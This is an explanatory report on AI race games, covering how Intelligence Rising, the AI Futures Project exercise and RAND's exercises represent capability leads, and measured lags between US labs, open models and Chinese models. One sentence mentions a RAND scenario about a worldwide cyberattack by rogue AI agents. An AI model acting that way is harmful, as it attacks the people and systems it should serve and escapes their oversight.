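# Modeling capability diffusion and catch-up between rivals in AI race games

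## What a capability lead is and how AI race games represent it

In an AI race game, people play the governments and companies that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers run these games for officials, students and employees of AI companies, both to teach and to explore how a contest between rivals such as the United States and China might unfold. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) traces the games to military wargames, which Prussians developed in the late 18th century to teach strategy.

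Any AI race game has to set how far ahead the leading player is and how quickly the others catch up. Suppose an American company builds a system that can do AI research by itself. If rivals match it within months, the company gains a brief commercial advantage and everyone has to live with several such systems. If rivals need five years, the company or its government may be able to dictate terms. Choosing one of these catch-up times, or leaving a referee to improvise one, therefore strongly shapes the story that players get. It is fair to ask whether a game's leads are too long or too short compared with those real developers have held, and the answer may differ for companies and states.

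Most of these games are tabletop exercises, in which a few people, split into teams, take turns making decisions about an unfolding scenario while someone tracks the consequences. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places the tabletop exercise between the decision game and the full-scale wargame. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering prompts and discussing their answers, and their choices usually don't affect the scenario. A full-scale wargame runs for days and can take a year to prepare.

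In a typical turn of a tabletop exercise, the teams negotiate, then each team commits to its actions. It announces some to the room and tells others only to the adjudicator, the person or group that decides what happens (wargamers call this a white cell). The adjudicator often rolls dice, then describes the new state of the world. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator decided the effect, telling the players that they had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are.

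### Lead, lag, diffusion and catch-up

A capability lead is how far one player's best AI system is ahead of a rival's. One can measure it as a lag, which is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower matching it, or as a score gap, which is the difference between the two systems on some capability scale on a single date.

When progress is steady, a lead measured in points converts easily into one measured in months. If both developers gain 12 points a year and the follower trails by 6 points, the lag is six months. If both then double their pace to 24 points a year and the follower still repeats the leader's results six months later, the lag stays the same but the score gap grows to 12 points. The leader would appear to pull away in a game that tracks only points, but not in one that tracks only months.

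Diffusion is the spread of a capability, or the knowledge needed to build it, from the player who has it to others. It can be deliberate, as when a lab publishes a paper, or involuntary, as when a spy copies its files. Catch-up is broader and covers any narrowing of a lead, whether through diffusion or through the follower's own research, such as rediscovering a technique independently. Designers have reason to separate the two because a leader can limit diffusion by guarding its secrets and paying its staff to stay, but can do little about a rival's own discoveries short of sabotage. Games that quantify diffusion use a closure rate, the share of the score gap that diffusion removes in one turn. With a closure rate of 30 percent, a gap of 10 points shrinks to 7 over a turn, before counting either side's new research.

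Writers on economics and policy often use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology's use through firms, hospitals and armies, which is better called adoption. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, describes national competition in AI as a pentathlon, and lists the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) separately from the race to adopt AI at scale in the economy. A country could easily trail in the first race and lead in the second, for example if its best lab is a year behind but its factories make more use of year-old models than any other country's do. If a game rewards a follower for widespread use of AI, the reward represents adoption rather than a shrinking capability lead.

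### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a useful running example because its designers have described it at some length. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and two researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out a first role play in 2017. For about two years the game had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, and an adjudicator, called the facilitator, decided the results. A design workshop in 2019 produced the first structured version, and an online version followed in 2020. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, during which the core rules barely changed.

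In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a newcomer sees people sitting around a table scattered with cards and dice. A session takes about four hours and usually has four to twelve players, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Each round represents two years, and a whole game often covers ten to fourteen years.

The game has four teams, two states and two companies. They are usually the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent, though Microsoft or Baidu has replaced one of the companies in some sessions. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, soft power shapes narratives, legislation and the movement of talent, hard power is military, and cyber power is used to hack other teams and to keep them out. Teams can spend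 money to increase all three.

In each round, a team takes two policy actions, at least one of them in public. It can propose anything, such as a treaty, tax, blockade or bribe. The limit of two is meant to force a government to choose between, for example, regulating its own companies and spying on someone else's. The team also assigns its AI "talent", tokens representing research capacity, to projects. All teams commit before they know what the others have done, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. If a team keeps its research secret, the facilitator reports the result only to that team.

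Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. The online version has two lanes, one for language and world-modelling and one for reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. At the last of the tree's four levels, basic research makes possible two kinds of what the designers call radically transformative AI (RTAI): a goal-driven AGI, or a broad collection of AI services that together can do comparable work.

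Dice decide whether research succeeds. In the 2019 version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolls one die for each talent on a project, and on the player slides a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. If a single success is enough, a project with *n* talents succeeds in a given turn with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ:

| Talents on the project | Chance of success in one turn | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
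| 1 | 33% | 3 turns (6 years) |
| 2 | 56% | 1.8 turns (3.6 years) |
| 3 | 70% | 1.4 turns (2.8 years) |
| 4 | 80% | 1.25 turns (2.5 years) |
| 6 | 91% | 1.1 turns (2.2 years) |

With these numbers, a large advantage in resources gives a fairly modest advantage in time. Suppose Alphabet puts four talents and Tencent two on the same technology, both starting in the same turn and working in secret. Alphabet succeeds in an earlier turn 39 percent of the time and Tencent 12 percent. In the remaining 49 percent they succeed in the same turn, so the lag between them is zero. Because each round lasts two years, the game makes the strong assumption that a lead is either zero or at least two years, and it cannot represent a research lead of eight months.

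Success also brings rewards outside the tree, as three sample cards in the slides show. A paper on a "General Language Model" adds a point of talent, which gives the player another die in later rounds. A product built on the same technology adds to the budget, and a capability called "Automated Propaganda" adds soft power. A player can therefore be ahead in three ways: further along the tree, richer in talent and so faster, or stronger in the powers that AI increases. Only the first is strictly a capability lead, though the other two will matter just as much to players.

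The victory conditions come close to defining a durable lead, meaning one that lasts long enough to change who wins or what the leader can impose. A team wins if one of its powers or its budget stays 3 points above the next highest for a full turn, which is two years in game time. It also wins by safely developing a transformative technology. Everyone loses if a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero, or if someone develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. The 3-point rule ignores position on the tree, so a team could in principle have the best AI in the world and still lose to a rival with a larger stock of cyber power.

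### Where capability passes from one team to another

Without diffusion between the two labs, the larger one, with four talents, would need about ten years on average to reach the top, and the smaller one, with two, would need a little over fourteen. This assumes that each lab must make one discovery at each of the four levels and never gains or loses talent. Since a session covers ten to fourteen years, the leader would typically finish alone, and the follower would reach the top just after the session ended. These figures are rough, because in real sessions talent grows and teams change projects. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in practice several teams often reach RTAI together on the final turn, and the contrast gives an idea of how much depends on the routes by which one team's progress reaches another.

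Publication is the simplest route. When a team researches in public, everyone can build on its breakthrough in basic research. In an example from the same paper, several companies respond to a published breakthrough by allocating large amounts of research capacity to building RTAI at the same time. The followers still have to spend their own talent on turning the discovery into a working system. Publication therefore closes the whole gap in basic knowledge within a turn but does not change the gap in finished systems.

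The facilitator can also introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery. Participants play only two companies, and this represents the work of all the others. Within the game's world, it may not count as diffusion, because nobody took the idea from the leader, but it has the same effect on the lead as if the leader had published the idea.

Teams steal research through policy actions. A team with strong cyber power can try to copy another's research secrets, which the designers treat as equivalent to taking a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Allies may pool their cyber power in defence, but the attack can still succeed on a lucky roll. States can also use older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees. Unlike publication, theft requires the follower to use one of its two actions and some of its power, and to risk exposure. It also helps only the thief and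 anyone the thief chooses to share with.

Recruitment, by contrast, changes the two labs' speeds without changing their positions on the tree. If Tencent lures one talent away from Alphabet, a contest of four dice against two becomes three against three, and each lab now has a 70 percent chance of success per turn. This loses some realism, because an engineer who changes employers brings knowledge as well as labor. The online version loses more detail by combining researchers, data and computing power into one measure of research capacity, so hiring scientists and buying chips count as the same kind of gain.

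A runner-up can also narrow the gap by slowing the leader. For example, China may blockade Taiwan, which cuts the supply of chips to American companies and slows their research. No capability spreads to the follower in such a case, so counting these episodes would overstate how quickly capability diffuses in the game.

### What the facilitator decides

Under these rules, how long a lead lasts depends on several factors and isn't set by any single number. The tree, the dice and the talent scores are fixed or at least visible. The other factors are how often teams publish, whether their thefts succeed, and what the facilitator rules during the game.

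The facilitator resolves every free-form action, setting the difficulty of a theft or a recruitment drive, for example, and narrates the consequences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differ slightly, for instance on what happens when a government nationalises a company or how safe an advanced system turns out to be. Rulings on independent discoveries probably affect the length of a lead most. A facilitator could properly introduce one whenever a team pulls ahead, if they expect AI knowledge to leak quickly, or introduce none for three rounds, if they expect secrecy to hold.

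All three facilitators helped create the game and wrote the paper about it, and they acknowledge that they push its stories in particular directions, both knowingly and unknowingly. They also compared notes throughout, so their impressions are not independent. If all three think that leads are short, then short leads in 43 games would mostly reflect that belief.

Some practices limit the facilitator's influence. CSER credits the move from free-form play to written rules with making sessions more consistent and letting less expert people run them. In the early free-form sessions, the facilitator revealed any hidden facts at the end and asked players to record where they disagreed with a ruling. Avin and colleagues call this practice crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. The end of a session is also a good time to ask how long the leader's advantage lasted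 and why. A lead in Intelligence Rising is still mostly a result of play, and the facilitator's rulings can lengthen it or cut it short at several points. It is also partly an input, since the American companies have a talent advantage that the Chinese side must overcome.

### Exercises that begin with the lead already set

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, instead starts its exercise partway through its best-known work, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, play opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a "superhuman coder", a system that outdoes the best human programmers. China is close behind and has already stolen the system's weights, so it can run a copy. AI is speeding up research on both sides. Between 8 and 14 people play for four hours, and the group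 has run the exercise more than 30 times.

Here the opening lead is an input, and on one measure it is close to zero because both sides have the same model. Any advantage the American company keeps must lie in what it can do next with its computing power, its staff, and any unpublished ideas the thieves missed. The stolen model doesn't include progress made after the theft, so the gap opens again if the company's research then runs faster than China's. The players and the adjudicator determine whether that happens.

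The designers start this late because they regard April 2027 as the last point at which their scenario is anything like a robust prediction. Before then they expect no major government intervention, and they doubt that any company's security will be good enough to stop China. This seems a sensible use of four hours, since it skips the years in which the players would have had little to decide. But it means the AI Futures exercise cannot test its assumption that security will fail. The theft has already happened when play begins, whereas in Intelligence Rising a theft takes up an action and may fail. A player who thinks that good security could have preserved a lead of a year or two has no way to try it.

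RAND goes further in its Day After AGI exercises and scripts the whole course of events in advance. Participants play senior American officials. A simulated National Security Advisor leads them through a crisis, and they discuss options presented by their staffs before recommending a response to the President. Girven, writing for RAND's programme on the geopolitics of AGI, describes two-hour sessions and counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

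Many of these sessions have little to do with a race. RAND gives its reports on the exercises the same main title, *Infinite Potential*. The report on the "Robot Insurgency" scenario is about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Another, Sytsma (2026), combines observations from 26 games about economic disruption, where adoption matters far more than who has the best model.

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of the "Two Moonshots" scenario, which is built around a capability lead. In the first turn, participants hear from the intelligence agencies that China's leadership has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support and says that it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI. Both events are scripted. No participant plays China or the company,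 no dice decide whether the programme succeeds, and participants' advice in the first turn does not affect the company's announcement in the second. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' classification, this is closer to a decision game than to a tabletop exercise with consequences.

The lead is an input here too, but participants receive it as two claims. If both are true, the United States is ahead by up to a year. If the company is exaggerating, or the Chinese timetable is propaganda, the lead could be much smaller or much larger. Participants had to judge how far to believe each claim. Those who thought that reaching AGI first would confer a lasting advantage argued for a more aggressive response. They also wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether such an advantage would last, which it could hardly do without some way of measuring the lead.

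## Measuring the lead and setting the starting gap

The officials in RAND's exercise had no way to check how far ahead the American company was. Outside the exercise, researchers estimate such leads by giving rival models the same tests and plotting each model's score against its release date, which produces a rising line for each player. The horizontal distance between two lines is the lag, and the vertical distance is the score gap.

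When progress speeds up, a follower with a constant time lag falls further behind in score, as in the earlier example of a follower six months behind. If the score gap stays constant instead, the lag gets shorter. In the invented case below, the leader gains one point a month for a year and then two points a month. Follower A stays six months behind, and follower B stays six points behind.

| Month | Leader's score | A's score | A's score gap | B's score | B's lag |
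|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 | 100 | 6 points | 100 | 6 months |
| 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 106 | 6 months |
| 18 | 124 | 112 | 12 points | 118 | 3 months |
| 24 | 136 | 124 | 12 points | 130 | 3 months |

B never gains a point on the leader, but its time lag halves in the second year. A designer who starts China "6 points behind" therefore also sets a time lag, which changes whenever the game's pace of research changes.

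*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two ways to measure a lag in months. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Players mostly care about the forward-looking lag because it determines how long they can use an advantage. But it is a forecast, and nearly all published figures are backward-looking. The two lags are equal only if the follower advances from its current level to the leader's as quickly as the leader did.

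### Open-weight models against closed ones

Many of the best-documented lags come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) using a method that examiners developed to compare students. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model gets the single capability number that best predicts its results. Models can be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

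In October 2025 Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models. Since the start of 2023, the open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points in score (0 to 14). At times there was no gap, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

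Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points (7 to 11) for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch also estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points should take 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months, which at first sight doesn't fit the four-month lag.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model then available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculates the whole index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. The open model counts as level with an older leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, even if it trails in the rest. When Epoch instead requires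 the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

The choice of rule can halve the measured lag. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model with a score of 151.6. Closed models first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so the strict lag was five months. But the uncertainty around Kimi's score ran from about 148 to 159. If the rule therefore counts Kimi as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, the lag drops to two and a half months, because no model beat GPT-5.2 Pro until February.

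The remaining month or so between six and 6.9 probably comes from rounding and from models arriving in jumps, while the division assumes a straight line. For a game, six months is the better figure, because the 5 percent rule resolves nearly every doubt in the follower's favor. That suits someone testing whether a lag is statistically certain, but a designer wants the most likely value.

### Public and private tests

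Six months may still be too short, because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions. A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark, or accidentally train it on the answers.

A comparison across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, shows the size of this effect. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing some threshold, such as 30 percent correct, and an open model doing the same. In 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The private figure may be somewhat inflated because some testers protect their questions by running open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

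A government evaluation of a single model found an even wider spread. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had examined. On the results DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

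The individual scores suggest which kinds of test account for the six-month difference. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 got 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate software from one programming language to another, V4 got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78 percent. A game about research automation should probably give more weight to tests like PortBench, since rewriting large programs is closer to the work that a lab would hand over to AI.

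Several groups have measured the lag in cyber skills separately:

- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The low figure comes from short tasks and the high one from long simulated attacks on a company network.
- The Decoder reports a figure of about 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which compared the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete.
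- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result of 6 to 7 months from October 2026, for the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

These estimates agree quite well, considering that the groups used different tasks. In games where cyber power has its own score, such as Intelligence Rising, a follower could therefore reasonably start six months behind in cyber, whatever its position in other areas.

### The United States against China

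Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so in recent years the US-China gap is largely the same as the gap between open and closed models. A designer shouldn't add the two together. The China lag averages seven months and the open lag 3.5, over almost the same years, partly because some of the best open models in 2023 and 2024 were American, especially Llama. They kept the open lag short while Chinese developers were further back. Epoch also treats two models as equal in the China comparison only if they are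 within one point of each other, which is much stricter than the 5 percent rule.

The lag since then has been a little above the average. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Kimi K2.5 passed OpenAI's o3 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3 came out. Chinese models passed GPT-5 in April, more than eight months after its release. Because both catch-ups are complete, these figures measure the forward-looking lag for two past leaders, and both are close to CAISI's eight months.

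Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and estimates of its lag ranged from weeks to months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had toppled the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. The analyst scaling01 put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular weighted average of benchmarks, but calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch index.

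The longer lag is more believable as a measure of general capability. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short programming problems, where K3 was strongest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit a flaw, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. K3 was clearly close to the frontier at some things, though, and a game that tracks skills separately could show that better than one with a single score.

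The newest figures suggest a wider gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the smallest on record. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that by 8 December the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 65. The gap was 18 points, or 28 percent of the leader's score, up from 4 points in January.

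Part of this widening comes from a change in the index, which now puts 60 percent of its weight on unpublished questions. But the latest increase, from 12 points to 18, took little more than a month, in which the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. The change looks less dramatic when the gap is measured in time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months, which is within the recent range but near its top.

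A faster leader would produce this pattern even if the follower copied as quickly as before. On the Epoch index, the best public score rose from about 160 in June 2026 to 174 in November, gaining in five months the 14 points that had previously taken a year. A follower whose score in November matched the best public score from early April would have been seven months behind, which is the long-run average, but about 16 points behind, which is twice the average gap in the spring. Follower A in the table of invented scores is in this situation.

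### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these figures describe the public frontier, the most capable models that outsiders can use. Labs also have models they are still testing or are holding back for safety or competitive reasons. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too low.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, although that version may not have been the final one. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations on 7 April. It never received an official score on the Epoch index, but scaling01 estimates 161 (158 to 166), compared with 157.7 for the best model then open to any customer. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which scores about 160. The company therefore had three and a half months in which it could use a model better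 than almost anything its customers could buy.

Adding Mythos Preview to the graph raises the leader's line and widens the score gap, but scaling01 points out that it does not change the backward-looking lag, because no Chinese model was anywhere near 161. A published lag of five months can therefore stay at five months while a lab builds something far stronger in private. The forward-looking lag does change. scaling01 forecast from the trends of individual labs that Moonshot or its Chinese rival Z.ai would reach Mythos Preview's level 8.6 to 8.8 months after its April launch, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. The trend for China as a whole gave a forecast of 11 months.

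These forecasts assume that followers will repeat the latest jump as smoothly as earlier ones. UK AISI warns against making that assumption from its own lag estimate, because the open models of July had matched closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought two of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had recorded.

A game in which labs use their best systems for research needs the lag between internal models. If the leader keeps each model in-house for *h*₁ months before release and the follower for *h*₂ months, then

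internal lag = public lag + *h*₁ − *h*₂.

If the public lag is seven months, and the leader waits three and a half months before releasing while the follower waits one, the internal lag is nine and a half months. The leader's figure comes from Anthropic's delay with Mythos-level capability. The follower's is a guess, but scaling01 also thinks more thorough safety testing adds about a month to American release times. The correction matters most for games like the AI Futures exercise, which opens with a system that a company has just built and not yet sold.

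### One American lab against another

Leads between the top American companies are far shorter. The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's May 2026 data, together with later scores for Anthropic's Fable models, show how long each public leader lasted before a rival lab reached its score:

| Leader | Lab | Rival that matched or passed it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | OpenAI | Grok 4, xAI | 84 |
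| Grok 4 (July 2025) | xAI | GPT-5, OpenAI | 29 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI | Gemini 3 Pro, Google | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Google | GPT-5.2, OpenAI | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | OpenAI | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Google | GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | OpenAI | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | 96 |
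| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Anthropic | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | about 8 |

The median is 29 days. The list omits the changes of leader between June and November 2026, and some of the margins are tiny. Grok 4 beat o3 by a fifth of a point, well within the error. Still, no lead on the list lasted four months.

The most recent case, in the last row, began on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's newsletter, the Epoch Brief, gave it a record score of 174 on 11 November. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also from Epoch, reported that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gap would take more than four months to close. OpenAI closed it in about a week, presumably because its next model was nearly finished when Anthropic's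 came out. Between labs of similar strength, the score gap on one date is therefore a poor predictor of how long the lead will last.

The table counts only the first rival to catch up, so a lead over a particular lab can last longer. Anthropic needed seven months to pass o3. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark passed the level that OpenAI had reached four months earlier. Leads were also longer when fewer companies were competing. In Epoch AI's earlier scores, Anthropic first passed GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, almost a year after GPT-4's release, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of the index as a record. The order can also reverse, as shown by a chart in *how far do open weights trail the frontier* that plots OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in months and falls below zero when Anthropic is ahead.

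The United States has held the public lead continuously since 2023, but the leading American company has often changed within weeks. Designers can justify a lead of most of a year in a game with one American team and one Chinese team. The same lead between two American companies would be hard to defend from the recent record, unless the game assumes that the leading company is hiding some of its capabilities.

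### Starting gaps for a game

The table below gives public lags for a game that opens in late 2026. For the two leading labs, one month is close to the median of recent leads, and the range extends to the seven months Anthropic trailed o3. The range for open models runs from Epoch's lenient estimate of four months to the ten months seen on private tests. For China, the eight-month lag is based on CAISI's tests and the time Chinese models took to pass GPT-5. The upper limit of 14 months is the old GPT-4 record and about the lag implied by the latest date in scaling01's national forecast for matching Mythos Preview.

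Designers should keep the lag in months as the basic quantity and convert it to points using the pace of research in their game. The last column uses 14 points a year. At the pace of June to November 2026, the same lags would equal more than twice as many points. If players start with unreleased models, designers have to add the difference in holding times to the lag before converting it.

| Starting position | Central lag | Range | Score gap at 14 points a year |
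|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US lab against another leading US lab | 1 month | 0 to 7 months | 1 point (0 to 8) |
| Best closed model against best open-weight model | 6 months | 4 to 10 months | 7 points (5 to 12) |
| United States against China | 8 months | 4 to 14 months | 9 points (5 to 16) |

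## Choosing the rule by which the gap changes

Once a game has a starting gap, it needs a rule for how that gap changes from turn to turn. Designers have four main options: a fixed lag, a fixed share of the gap closed each turn, a discount on research a rival has already done, and a chance each turn of copying a discovery. These can give similar results while both sides progress steadily, but they differ when one side speeds up, stops, or cuts off the flow of knowledge. Players usually try to do at least one of these things.

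### A fixed lag

The simplest rule puts the follower where the leader was *k* turns ago:

follower's level now = leader's level *k* turns ago.

In a tabletop game, someone records the leader's score each turn and moves the follower's token to the leader's score from *k* turns earlier. In a game with a technology tree, the other teams receive each discovery *k* turns after the leader makes it. If the leader gains 8 points a turn and *k* is 2, the gap is 16 points.

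Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, used this rule to describe how quickly farmers and managers take up new techniques. They reasoned that educated people adopt inventions sooner, so more education means a shorter lag. But they thought it unreasonable that the lag stayed the same no matter how profitable the unused techniques were, and unrealistic that extra education shortened it immediately.

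The second complaint is easy to reproduce in a game. If a successful theft cuts *k* from 3 to 2, the follower's token advances by two turns' worth of the leader's progress in a single turn. The formula also leaves out the follower's own research, which is a bigger problem for players. A Chinese team ends up two turns behind whether it triples its research budget or spends nothing.

A softer version caps the gap between leader and follower. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) simulates two firms that climb a technology ladder through their own research. If the leader makes another discovery when the gap is already at its maximum, the follower automatically moves up a step too. In a game, this could be a rule that no player falls more than 16 points behind. Research then matters to the follower again, at least until the gap reaches the maximum. At that point,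 the follower can stop spending on research and still keep pace.

### Closing a share of the gap

Under this rule, diffusion removes the same fraction of the gap every turn, and research on both sides changes the gap as well:

new gap = old gap + leader's research − follower's research − closure rate × old gap.

Suppose the leader gains 8 points a turn from research, the follower gains 5 and the closure rate is 40 percent. Research adds 3 points to the gap each turn. Starting from 16 points, the gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly:

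| Turn | Gap at start | Removed by diffusion | Added by research | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 6.4 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 3 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 4.2 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Eventually | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3 | 7.5 |

The gap settles where diffusion removes as much as research adds:

resting gap = (leader's research − follower's research) ÷ closure rate = 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 points.

A gap that started at 2 points would grow to the same 7.5, so in a long game the starting gap matters less than the closure rate and the two research speeds. If both sides double their research, to 16 and 10 points, the resting gap doubles to 15 points, but the lag stays at just under one turn.

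Nelson and Phelps preferred this kind of model to the fixed lag, and found that a gap persists as long as the frontier keeps moving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the rule to two countries racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists. The follower does its own research and also closes a share of its gap with the leader every month.

The order of events and the rounding rule can change the result as much as the closure rate does. The table applies the 40 percent to the gap at the start of the turn, and the gap settles at 7.5 points. If the adjudicator adds the new research first and then closes 40 percent of the total, it settles at 4.5. Few players want to multiply by 0.4, so a designer might give the follower 2 free points for every full 5 points it trails, but the gap then ends up alternating between 9 and 10. A printed card listing 40 percent of each gap, rounded to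 the nearest whole point, works better and brings the gap from 16 down to 8, where it stays.

#### What a steady gap can hide

The gap can stay constant even while the follower gains a lot from the leader. In the example, once the gap stops changing, the follower gets 3 of its 8 points a turn from the leader. If the leader shut off diffusion, the gap would grow by 3 points every turn.

The same goes for the gap between the United States and China. Take the starting position from the previous section, with China 9 points behind and the leader gaining 14 points a year, and suppose that this gap is steady. Each row below would produce it:

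| Closure rate per year | China's own research | Gained from diffusion | Gap a year after diffusion stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 points | 0 | 9 points |
| 25% | 11.8 points | 2.2 points | 11.2 points |
| 50% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points | 13.5 points |
| 72% | 7.5 points | 6.5 points | 15.5 points |

A designer therefore can't infer the closure rate from a measured lag. The choice matters to an American team deciding whether to use an action on security, which would achieve nothing in the top row but add more than 6 points to the lead within a year in the bottom row.

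One way to tell the rows apart would be to watch what happens when the leader stops. A follower that depends on diffusion slows down as it gets closer, because it has less left to copy. In Gan's figures, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader if it gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, 7.6 months if it gets 41 percent, and 6 months if it relies only on its own research. Gan inferred the 81 percent from the 12 months, which came from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. No leading country has yet halted its AI research, so the 81 percent remains a guess, and a game that uses it should also be run with a lower number.

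#### Fitting the rate to the length of a turn

It is easier to think about diffusion as a half-life, the time it would take to halve the gap if neither side did any new research. For a half-life *h* and a turn of length *T*,

closure rate = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*).

Gan's calibration closes 10.6 percent of the gap a month, which is a half-life of about six and a half months. In games with longer turns, the same speed of diffusion gives these rates:

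| Length of a turn | Closure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% |
| 3 months | 27% |
| 6 months | 47% |
| 1 year | 72% |
| 2 years | 92% |

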